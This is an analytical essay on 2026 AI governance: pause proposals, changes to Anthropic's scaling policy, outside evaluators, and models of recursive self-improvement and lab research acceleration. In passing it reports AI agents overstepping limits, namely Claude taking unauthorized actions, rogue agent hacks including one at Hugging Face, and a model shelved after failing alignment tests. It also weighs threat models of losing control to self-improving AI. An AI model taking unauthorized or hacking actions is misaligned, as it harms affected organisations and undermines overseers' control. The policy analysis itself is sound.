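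Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that anyone with such doubts about a bridge would close it immediately. He also suspected that "emerging risks" makes the public think of hacking, while many signatories mean something far worse. thezvi answered that the ambiguity is deliberate and that a blunter letter could not have gathered so many important signatures. That is probably true, but a government that thinks the problem is hacking may build tools too weak to restrain an intelligence explosion.

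### What the labs have done

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of pausing alone if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, describe the main changes:

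| | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it cannot put the required safeguards in place | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Once a model can replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic must show that the risks are acceptable | Once a model can compress two years of past progress into one, Anthropic pursues its published safety goals |
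| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it paused while others continued. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The company also argued that a threshold that triggers a costly pause gives a lab a reason to deny having crossed it.

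The old commitment was weaker than many people had assumed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but decided that candour was better than a promise the company would not keep. Still, they point out that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while deploying the model anyway would not have the same effect.

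Six months later, both leading labs announced that they had paused some work anyway. OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn a reward) for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

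These pauses show that a lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks without a treaty. They are weaker evidence about longer pauses, because the two main rivals slowed at about the same time, so neither had to let the other get ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan (2026) interviewed for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called them a good first step. But he wants pacing that is predictable and verifiable, and he thinks the companies still lack serious preventative controls.

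In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. This is better evidence of restraint than a letter, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up fairly little.

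The labs have also begun to give outsiders access. In May 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public version. That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that allow it to redact confidential information and request delays.

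Anthropic compares its assessors to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for regulators who can close a bank, while METR can only publish its findings. When METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in November, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders could read METR's conclusions but could not fully check the reasons for them. An international deal would face the same problem, because each side would want proof that its rivals had slowed but would not want to reveal how its own models work.

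### Racing toward what they warn of

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the dropped pause commitment. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some want AI development to go faster, so the signatories agree more about Anthropic's conduct than about what it should do instead.

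Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, put the objection simply in July 2026: "They could just stop." Some of the criticism comes from people who have worked at the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, urged safety-minded staff to resign too.

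The labs reply that one lab stopping on its own would do little. If the leading lab is three months ahead and closes, it delays the frontier by about three months, and the runner-up takes over. If the leader was also the most careful, the world loses its safest developer in exchange for that short delay. Anthropic adds that a lab that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

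This argument reasonably describes what would happen if one lab closed tomorrow, but it leaves out the pressure that the lab puts on its competitors by staying in the race. Harris's history of how fear of one lab led to the founding of the next suggests that this pressure is considerable. Even a careless lab can make the same argument if it believes its rivals are worse. Anthropic's version depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which is harder for outsiders to believe now that it has given up its clearest commitment to stop.

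The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a middle course between stopping and racing, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else could use it for that. The frontier would still advance whenever a rival used the best model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to that rival, although Howard claims that "by definition" the frontier would not advance. It might advance more slowly, and the leader would find it harder to pull away. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he thinks that a company that says it wants one should accept this rule. Anthropic, however, uses its best model for this kind of research.

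Bengio urges safety staff to leave, but whether they should depends on whether they can change what their employers do. A pseudonymous commentator called Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the summer's pauses were a success for "Pacing the Frontier". But the pauses also followed a series of embarrassing hacks, which might have been enough to cause them. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety teams can sometimes stop a release, though not that they can stop companies from racing each other. Safety staff who stay also help their company compete.

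### Who gains from the warnings

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, called for an option to pause just as it was preparing to go public. Quartz read Amodei's essay as partly a "positioning statement" that presents his company as the only one in the gold rush worrying aloud. Other critics suspect that the big labs want rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

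The state laws that Anthropic has supported are evidence against that last suspicion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, but exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A commercial motive also wouldn't make the warnings false. Bengio and Soares, who don't run frontier labs and criticize the labs more harshly than the labs criticize themselves, warn of the same dangers.

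Commercial interest may be a better guide to which remedies a lab will support. A verified pause would suit the companies in the lead, and chip controls mainly burden their Chinese rivals. By contrast, protection against theft by foreign states is expensive for Anthropic itself, and the company moved this measure from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Opponents of restraint have commercial interests too. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Days earlier, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had backed a letter in favour of open models.

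### Building the brake in time

If the labs keep building, the option to pause has to exist before anyone needs it. Jack Clark gave a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The longer of Scott Alexander's estimates for chip-monitoring equipment is two years. If governments had started a serious effort when the letter appeared in July 2026 and had needed that long, they would have finished only about five months before the end of 2028. A delay in either the engineering or the diplomacy could easily use up those months.

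The Trump administration shows little sign of starting. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Some politicians are more receptive. Representative Josh Gottheimer supported the letter in *STATEMENT* (2026). The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a separate letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But labs that slow down together without government approval may face legal trouble, and chatbot subscribers have already sued four labs over an alleged agreement to slow down.

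The signatories can answer that all this is a reason to begin at once. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, would start with stronger rules on what American labs disclose about their training and internal use of AI. Those rules would not require an agreement with China. He accepts that people may never use the tools for coordinating a slowdown, but he thinks building them is urgent. The burden of building them would be small compared with the harm they might prevent.

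The danger is that labs will use the possibility of slowing down later to justify accelerating now. ControlAI and MIRI would say that labs should not be racing if nobody can yet stop the race. Amodei thinks much stronger action may eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. That evidence could arrive before rivals can verify a pause. Anthropic's promise to slow down applies only if the others do too, so it does not cover that case. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy left it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet the commitments that don't depend on other labs.

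## Adapt step by step, without a single path

Bans, treaties and brakes are all meant for a moment when AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any lab achievement will change the world that suddenly. They expect AI to transform society over decades, while people adjust their jobs, laws and defences. If they are right, there is no deadline to meet, and planning around one may itself do harm.

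### Capability and diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", though Narayanan puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They use the term to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which would make the history of earlier technologies useless as a guide.

That history suggests a long delay between what a technology can do and what it changes. Narayanan described the stages in a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then restructure around what the products make possible. When electricity reached factories, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and kept the rest of the layout, which didn't work. The gains came when they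 realised they could send power wherever they needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required changes to training, hiring and labour law. Narayanan thinks this last stage has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents early.

Part of the delay comes from the technology itself. Suppose an AI agent scores 70% on an invoice-processing test. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of invoice, a company can give it those and keep people on the rest. If it fails at random, the company will have to check every invoice to find the 30 or so in every 100 that are wrong. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished the two cases. The team also measured how well agents coped with small changes, recognised their own failures and avoided irreversible damage. Over about two years of new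 models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Even a reliable agent may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who could do that third instantly would be only 1.5 times as productive. This assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other two-thirds, which is less certain now that agents also plan and test software.

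This argument is stronger for the economy than for the self-improvement threshold. A lab doesn't have to reorganise hospitals or rewrite labour law before it uses a new model in its own research. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for such changes either. They therefore need separate arguments about the labs and about misuse, and they offer both.

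### Their answer to the advances of 2026

Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but says it doesn't worry him much. A lab that announces it may only have let a model propose changes to its successor, test them automatically and keep the ones that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine tuning of a model's settings. The lab may instead mean that AI has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas feed into the field. He expects large gains of the first kind, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. He argues that superintelligence wouldn't follow automatically, because much of what people expect from it depends on things outside the lab, such as clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. But such limits mostly hold back benefits, since someone using a model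 to make a pathogen would not need a clinical trial.

When a company reports an advance, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues tend to ask how it was achieved. In May 2026, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google also did not report checking whether the agents had copied any of the toy operating systems that students often write and post online. Rabanser and colleagues still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods.

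They also run their own tests. In one project, they give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have written up but not yet published. The agents can't look up the answer, and the judges have already thought about the problem for months. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in early results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" papers that agents produced. The evidence is thin so far, since Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as two case studies.

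*The missing quadrant*, published on 10 November, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Ten days later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. A computer can check every line of the proof, so in that respect it fits the paper's distinction. But it makes it much harder to maintain Narayanan's claim in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific invention, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow domains. He treats creativity as untestable, yet a model may have to become creative to learn to produce proofs that a checker will accept.

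In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including attempts to make AI better at making AI. Engineers can test some AI research this way, for example by measuring whether a change makes training cheaper, but they can't easily score a research direction that may take three years to produce results. How far AI can speed up its own development depends partly on how much of the work can be readily tested.

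Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress toward self-improvement partly to get early warning. But a warning is useful only if people can still respond to it, so even this view gives some reason to prepare for such a discontinuity before the warning comes.

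### Resilience against misuse

To deal with attackers, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military force, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to get. But the core techniques for building AI are widely known, and in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models and restrict open ones, then perhaps do the same for the next powerful technology.

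In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts much of the case for worrying about catastrophic misuse but concludes that strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and damage freedom. Supporters of Plan A would reply that advanced chips are as good a bottleneck as uranium. Chips limit who can reach the frontier first, but they do less to stop others from matching last year's models with better algorithms, and misuse depends on that kind of spread.

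Computer security is the best precedent for resilience. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly a tool for defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay more people to report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

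Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of slow diffusion counts against this plan. Attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, but a hospital has to find money, hire someone who understands the tool and replace equipment that no longer gets updates. If organisations take decades to adapt to AI, many will be slow to defend themselves against it. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher restrictions that work less well.

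RAND suggests that governments have a selfish reason to get better at managing AI risk. A country that handles accidents and misuse well keeps more of AI's benefits, so this ability could become a competitive advantage.

### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed selectively speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Where defence is easy, he argues, people can stay safe without a powerful authority to protect them. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it remain free and decentralised.

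Against pandemics, he favours air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring and faster vaccines. For computing, he wants code that people can prove correct and "zero-knowledge" proofs, which let someone show, for example, that they are an adult without revealing who they are. For public debate, he likes Community Notes on X, which displays a correction only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. All of these would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

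Defence and attack are often hard to separate, however. An AI that can find software flaws for a hospital to fix can also find them for a gang to exploit. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) fears that researchers will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some might have no workable defence, and people would then be safe only if nobody developed the science behind them.

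Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, but he doesn't rely on it alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved insufficient, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial-scale chips would stop working unless international bodies kept approving them. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to favour one company over another.

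### Krier and Plan A

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objects to Plan A's method as well as its content. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his nine objections and answers each. Krier argues that a detailed scenario fixes its assumptions in advance and makes them look more coherent than they are. Plan A assumes very fast adoption and explosive growth, then recommends drastic measures based on both. He compares this to a highly leveraged bet. Governments normally draft strategies that keep their options open. Krier says Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error.

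The AI Futures Project replies that the planners of the Normandy landings also knew that events would not follow the plan, but could not have managed without one. It says Plan A would allow much more trial and error than the present race, in which labs would have a few months at most to try out alignment methods before they had to trust their AIs. Plan A would give them ten years and let outsiders see the research. This is a good reply if the race leaves only months, but Krier doubts that AI will advance so suddenly. The reply also applies better to companies, which could run thousands of experiments under the deal, than to the United States and China, which might get only one attempt at the deal itself.

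Krier also fears that officials could abuse the plan's inspection system, which he says would catch countries that cheat but would not prevent such abuse. The response is that a president can already commandeer an AI company or block it from deploying a model, and that open research would let the public see what officials see. One reader objected that exercising such powers today uses up political capital and may fail in court. One of the plan's defenders conceded that anyone who expects more government involvement to go badly has found "a genuine downside".

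The AI Futures Project accused Krier of misrepresenting Plan A, and on some points he did. Plan A wouldn't nationalise AI companies or appoint a central planner for the world. But several readers thought that other supposed misrepresentations were just disagreements. For instance, forcing companies to publish their research is a very large change to make at the start, even if it leaves more room to experiment afterwards. The plan's defender told another reader that the plan could work with looser transparency rules, so it is less rigid than Krier suggests.

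Krier finds it unimaginative to suppose that superintelligence could cure cancer but that problems of governance can only be solved by controls from above. He would rather see many competing institutions. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues that fixation on AGI and self-improvement narrows what people can imagine. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo also argued that the AI safety community tends to accumulate power, whatever its motives. He urged the community to care more about legitimacy and about having competent leaders who respond well to new information, because arguments that seem central today may soon be out of date.

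That advice holds whichever forecast is right. But people can also underestimate how fast things will move. According to Yudkowsky, a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters were still predicting one for 2035.

### Errors people can survive

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors and have time to correct them. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Von Neumann hoped people would get through, as they had before. Nielsen is less sure, because superintelligence may produce new dangers faster than people can deal with them.

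Suppose a country needs two years to investigate an accident and pass a law. If AI capabilities double every year, the law will apply to systems four times as capable as the one that caused the accident. If they double every three months, the systems will be 256 times as capable, and the lessons from the accident may no longer apply.

Narayanan replies that people decide where to use AI. He thinks letting AIs own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for democracy even if the AIs were aligned, so societies should refuse to hand over that power. Refusal might prevent a gradual loss of control, though competition would push companies to hand the power over. Refusal gives less protection against a failure inside a lab, such as the Hugging Face hack, which happened before anybody had decided to put OpenAI's agents in charge of anything. Everyone survived that failure, and the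 pauses in training that followed are how step-by-step adaptation should work. But a more capable system could do much more harm before anyone noticed.

Krier accepts that some risks, such as biological attacks, justify precautions before anything goes wrong, so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project partly about whether misaligned AI is one of them. He also points out that if researchers had paused at GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, they would know far less about how to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project agrees, which is why AI development continues under Plan A up to roughly the most capable systems that people can still control. But nobody knows in advance which experiment with more capable systems would be the first that people could not undo.

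### Policies with and without a threshold

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Some policies don't require one, because they help whether or not AI soon passes a self-improvement threshold. Other policies help in one case but do harm in the other.

| Policy | If there is a threshold and it is near | If there is not |
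|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers | Outsiders may get a warning in time | Customers and regulators find ordinary faults |
| Better defences for hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Some routes to mass harm close | Criminals and terrorists do less damage |
| More AI expertise in government | Officials can act quickly | Officials write better rules |
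| Open release of the most capable models | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | More people share power and can build defences |
| Strict limits on who may train or run advanced AI | Researchers gain time | A few companies gain power, and benefits arrive later |

Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides already support transparency, auditing and protection for safety research, but that the federal government had taken no concrete action by May 2026. *Radical Optionality* argues that uncertainty is a reason to build expertise in government. If transformative AI could arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do, governments should build the capacity to respond to many different outcomes.

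For the more divisive policies, a government can try to limit the harm if it turns out to be wrong. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes restricting only the development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

Equipment that could verify a pause is a harder case because it has to be built before anyone needs it. Krier's worry about abuse applies once the equipment exists, even if AI never becomes dangerous. Buterin's design would remove part of that worry, since an official could not use it to switch off a single company or critic.

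## How close AI is to improving itself, and whether control ends there

A government deciding whether to pay for equipment that could verify a pause would want to know how soon AI research could run without people, and whether people would lose control at that point. By late 2026 there was much better evidence about the timing than a year earlier, because an outside evaluator had spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research inside Anthropic. There is less evidence about loss of control.

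### What would count as crossing the threshold

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, a claim that opens Cunningham's (2026) survey of rival definitions, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, the argument was originally a response to the view that AI could never far exceed human ability. The speed of the process hardly mattered for that response, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning a treaty.

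The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has also shifted. *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* points out that in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Today's models have no special insight into their own workings, and the labs are instead automating the ordinary work of writing code, running experiments and training a new model. In a note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) found that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research that needs no people. The labs met the loosest definition long ago, but none has met the strictest.

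Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and separate the events it covers. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Either can happen without the other. A fully automated lab would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI researchers improved, so Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still did part of the work.

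The threshold is therefore unlikely to be a single date, but the pace could still change abruptly. Suppose a lab hands over one percentage point of its research each month, and machines do their part instantly. The work left to people then limits the lab's speed, as Amdahl's law describes. The lab would take 90 months to reach ten times its original speed, but only nine more to reach a hundred times. Real machines take time and need chips, so no lab would follow this curve exactly. But a lab could hand over most of its research with little acceleration, then speed up sharply near the end.

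### The feedback model

Forethought and several groups of economists use a simple model to study whether such acceleration would last. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, roughly how much a lab can get out of a fixed number of chips, and let *I* be all the research anyone has put into it so far. The model assumes that *A* is proportional to *I* raised to the power *r*. If *r* is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles efficiency. If *r* is 0.5, the accumulated research must quadruple to double efficiency.

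While people do the research, its speed depends on how many of them the lab hires. Once AIs do it, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips, so the speed of research rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the researchers now work twice as fast. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long. After a first doubling that takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

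| *r* | Second doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | More than 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. At 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in a little over nine years, so it can only describe the period before some limit takes hold. When *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows down, even with no people involved.

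The value of *r* depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress and on how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The speedup is less than proportional because some researchers duplicate one another's work. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, assumes that 1% more research effort speeds up progress by 0.4%, and that each 1% gain in efficiency makes further progress 0.32% harder. Dividing 0.4 by 0.32 gives an *r* of 1.25.

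### Why nobody knows *r*

The 1.25 comes from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, who estimated *r* for several kinds of software. For computer chess, which has the best data, they found 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That implies a 95% range of about 0.54 to 1.12. The study's estimates therefore fall on both sides of the line between acceleration and slowdown. Google DeepMind called the evidence inconclusive and said people should prepare for the possibility of explosive growth.

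*r* can also be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures, which support a wide range of values. If efficiency triples each year while research effort grows 2.5-fold, *r* is ln 3/ln 2.5, or 1.2. If effort grows 3.3-fold, as the world's stock of AI chips does, *r* falls to 0.9. But one 2026 estimate finds that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included, which would put *r* between 1.9 and 2.5. The labs could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much compute they used to train each model since 2024.

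Because software and compute have grown together, even an estimate based on perfect records may credit algorithms with gains that were possible only because labs had more chips to test them on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this point and adds that economists have checked models of this kind mostly against growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

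### Compute, experiments and data

An *r* above 1 is not enough if AI researchers also need something that better software can't supply. The most obvious candidate is compute for experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests they might get around this by learning more from small experiments, using less compute for each one, or working on ideas that need no experiments. Nobody has tested how much these methods would help.

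Another constraint is the work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that cheaper AI researchers give a lab more labour, while more capable ones shrink the set of tasks that only people can do. In the model, whichever improves more slowly, cost or capability, eventually limits the pace of progress. A lab that could run ten times as many copies each year would gain little if none of them could judge which experiment was worth running.

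AI may also speed up some parts of training and not others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a lab's training compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls to 50.5% of its original level, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect the largest gains where a computer can easily check the result, as when engineers make a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. To outsiders, the first year of a growth spurt would look much like the first year of an explosion.

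Google DeepMind's researchers describe recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are scaling up present methods, discovering a new paradigm, and having large groups of AI systems work together. The researchers also name limits on these routes, including the supply of training data, the speed of physical experiments, and the difficulty of forming truly new concepts from raw data. According to the summary *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), they expect these limits to make the transition gradual. A law against recursive self-improvement alone, as in the narrower bills in Congress, would leave the other three routes open.

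Cunningham and colleagues use the available evidence to estimate roughly whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. The best models have recently gained five points in about four months. Five points would have to double research productivity, but at 9% a point they raise it by only about half. They stress that the inputs are uncertain and that the gain per point has been rising. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it could become so soon.

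### What the labs have measured

In an early 2025 trial, METR found that developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that developers had probably become faster with the newer tools, but it could no longer measure the effect well. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR also considered Anthropic's survey of its own staff weak evidence, partly because earlier research had shown how poorly people judge their own speed-up.

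METR therefore looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the models improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

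The result depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The acceleration is also hard to see in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a pattern of one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe.

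METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these conclusions, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

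A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that *r* is above 1, because a one-off improvement in tools could also double it. The pace would then stay at the new level, whereas the feedback model with *r* above 1 predicts that it will keep rising. One year of data can't distinguish the two. The doubling still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

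How much AI speeds up research also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of past progress into one. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the report, which is too close to 2 to show clearly whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing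 what it expected from future models.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help had grown quieter, apparently because agents were answering the questions. But people still set the priorities, and agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI published these findings while its chief scientist was urging companies to slow down.

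By October, agents were completing, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for serving models. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid delegating what agents do badly.

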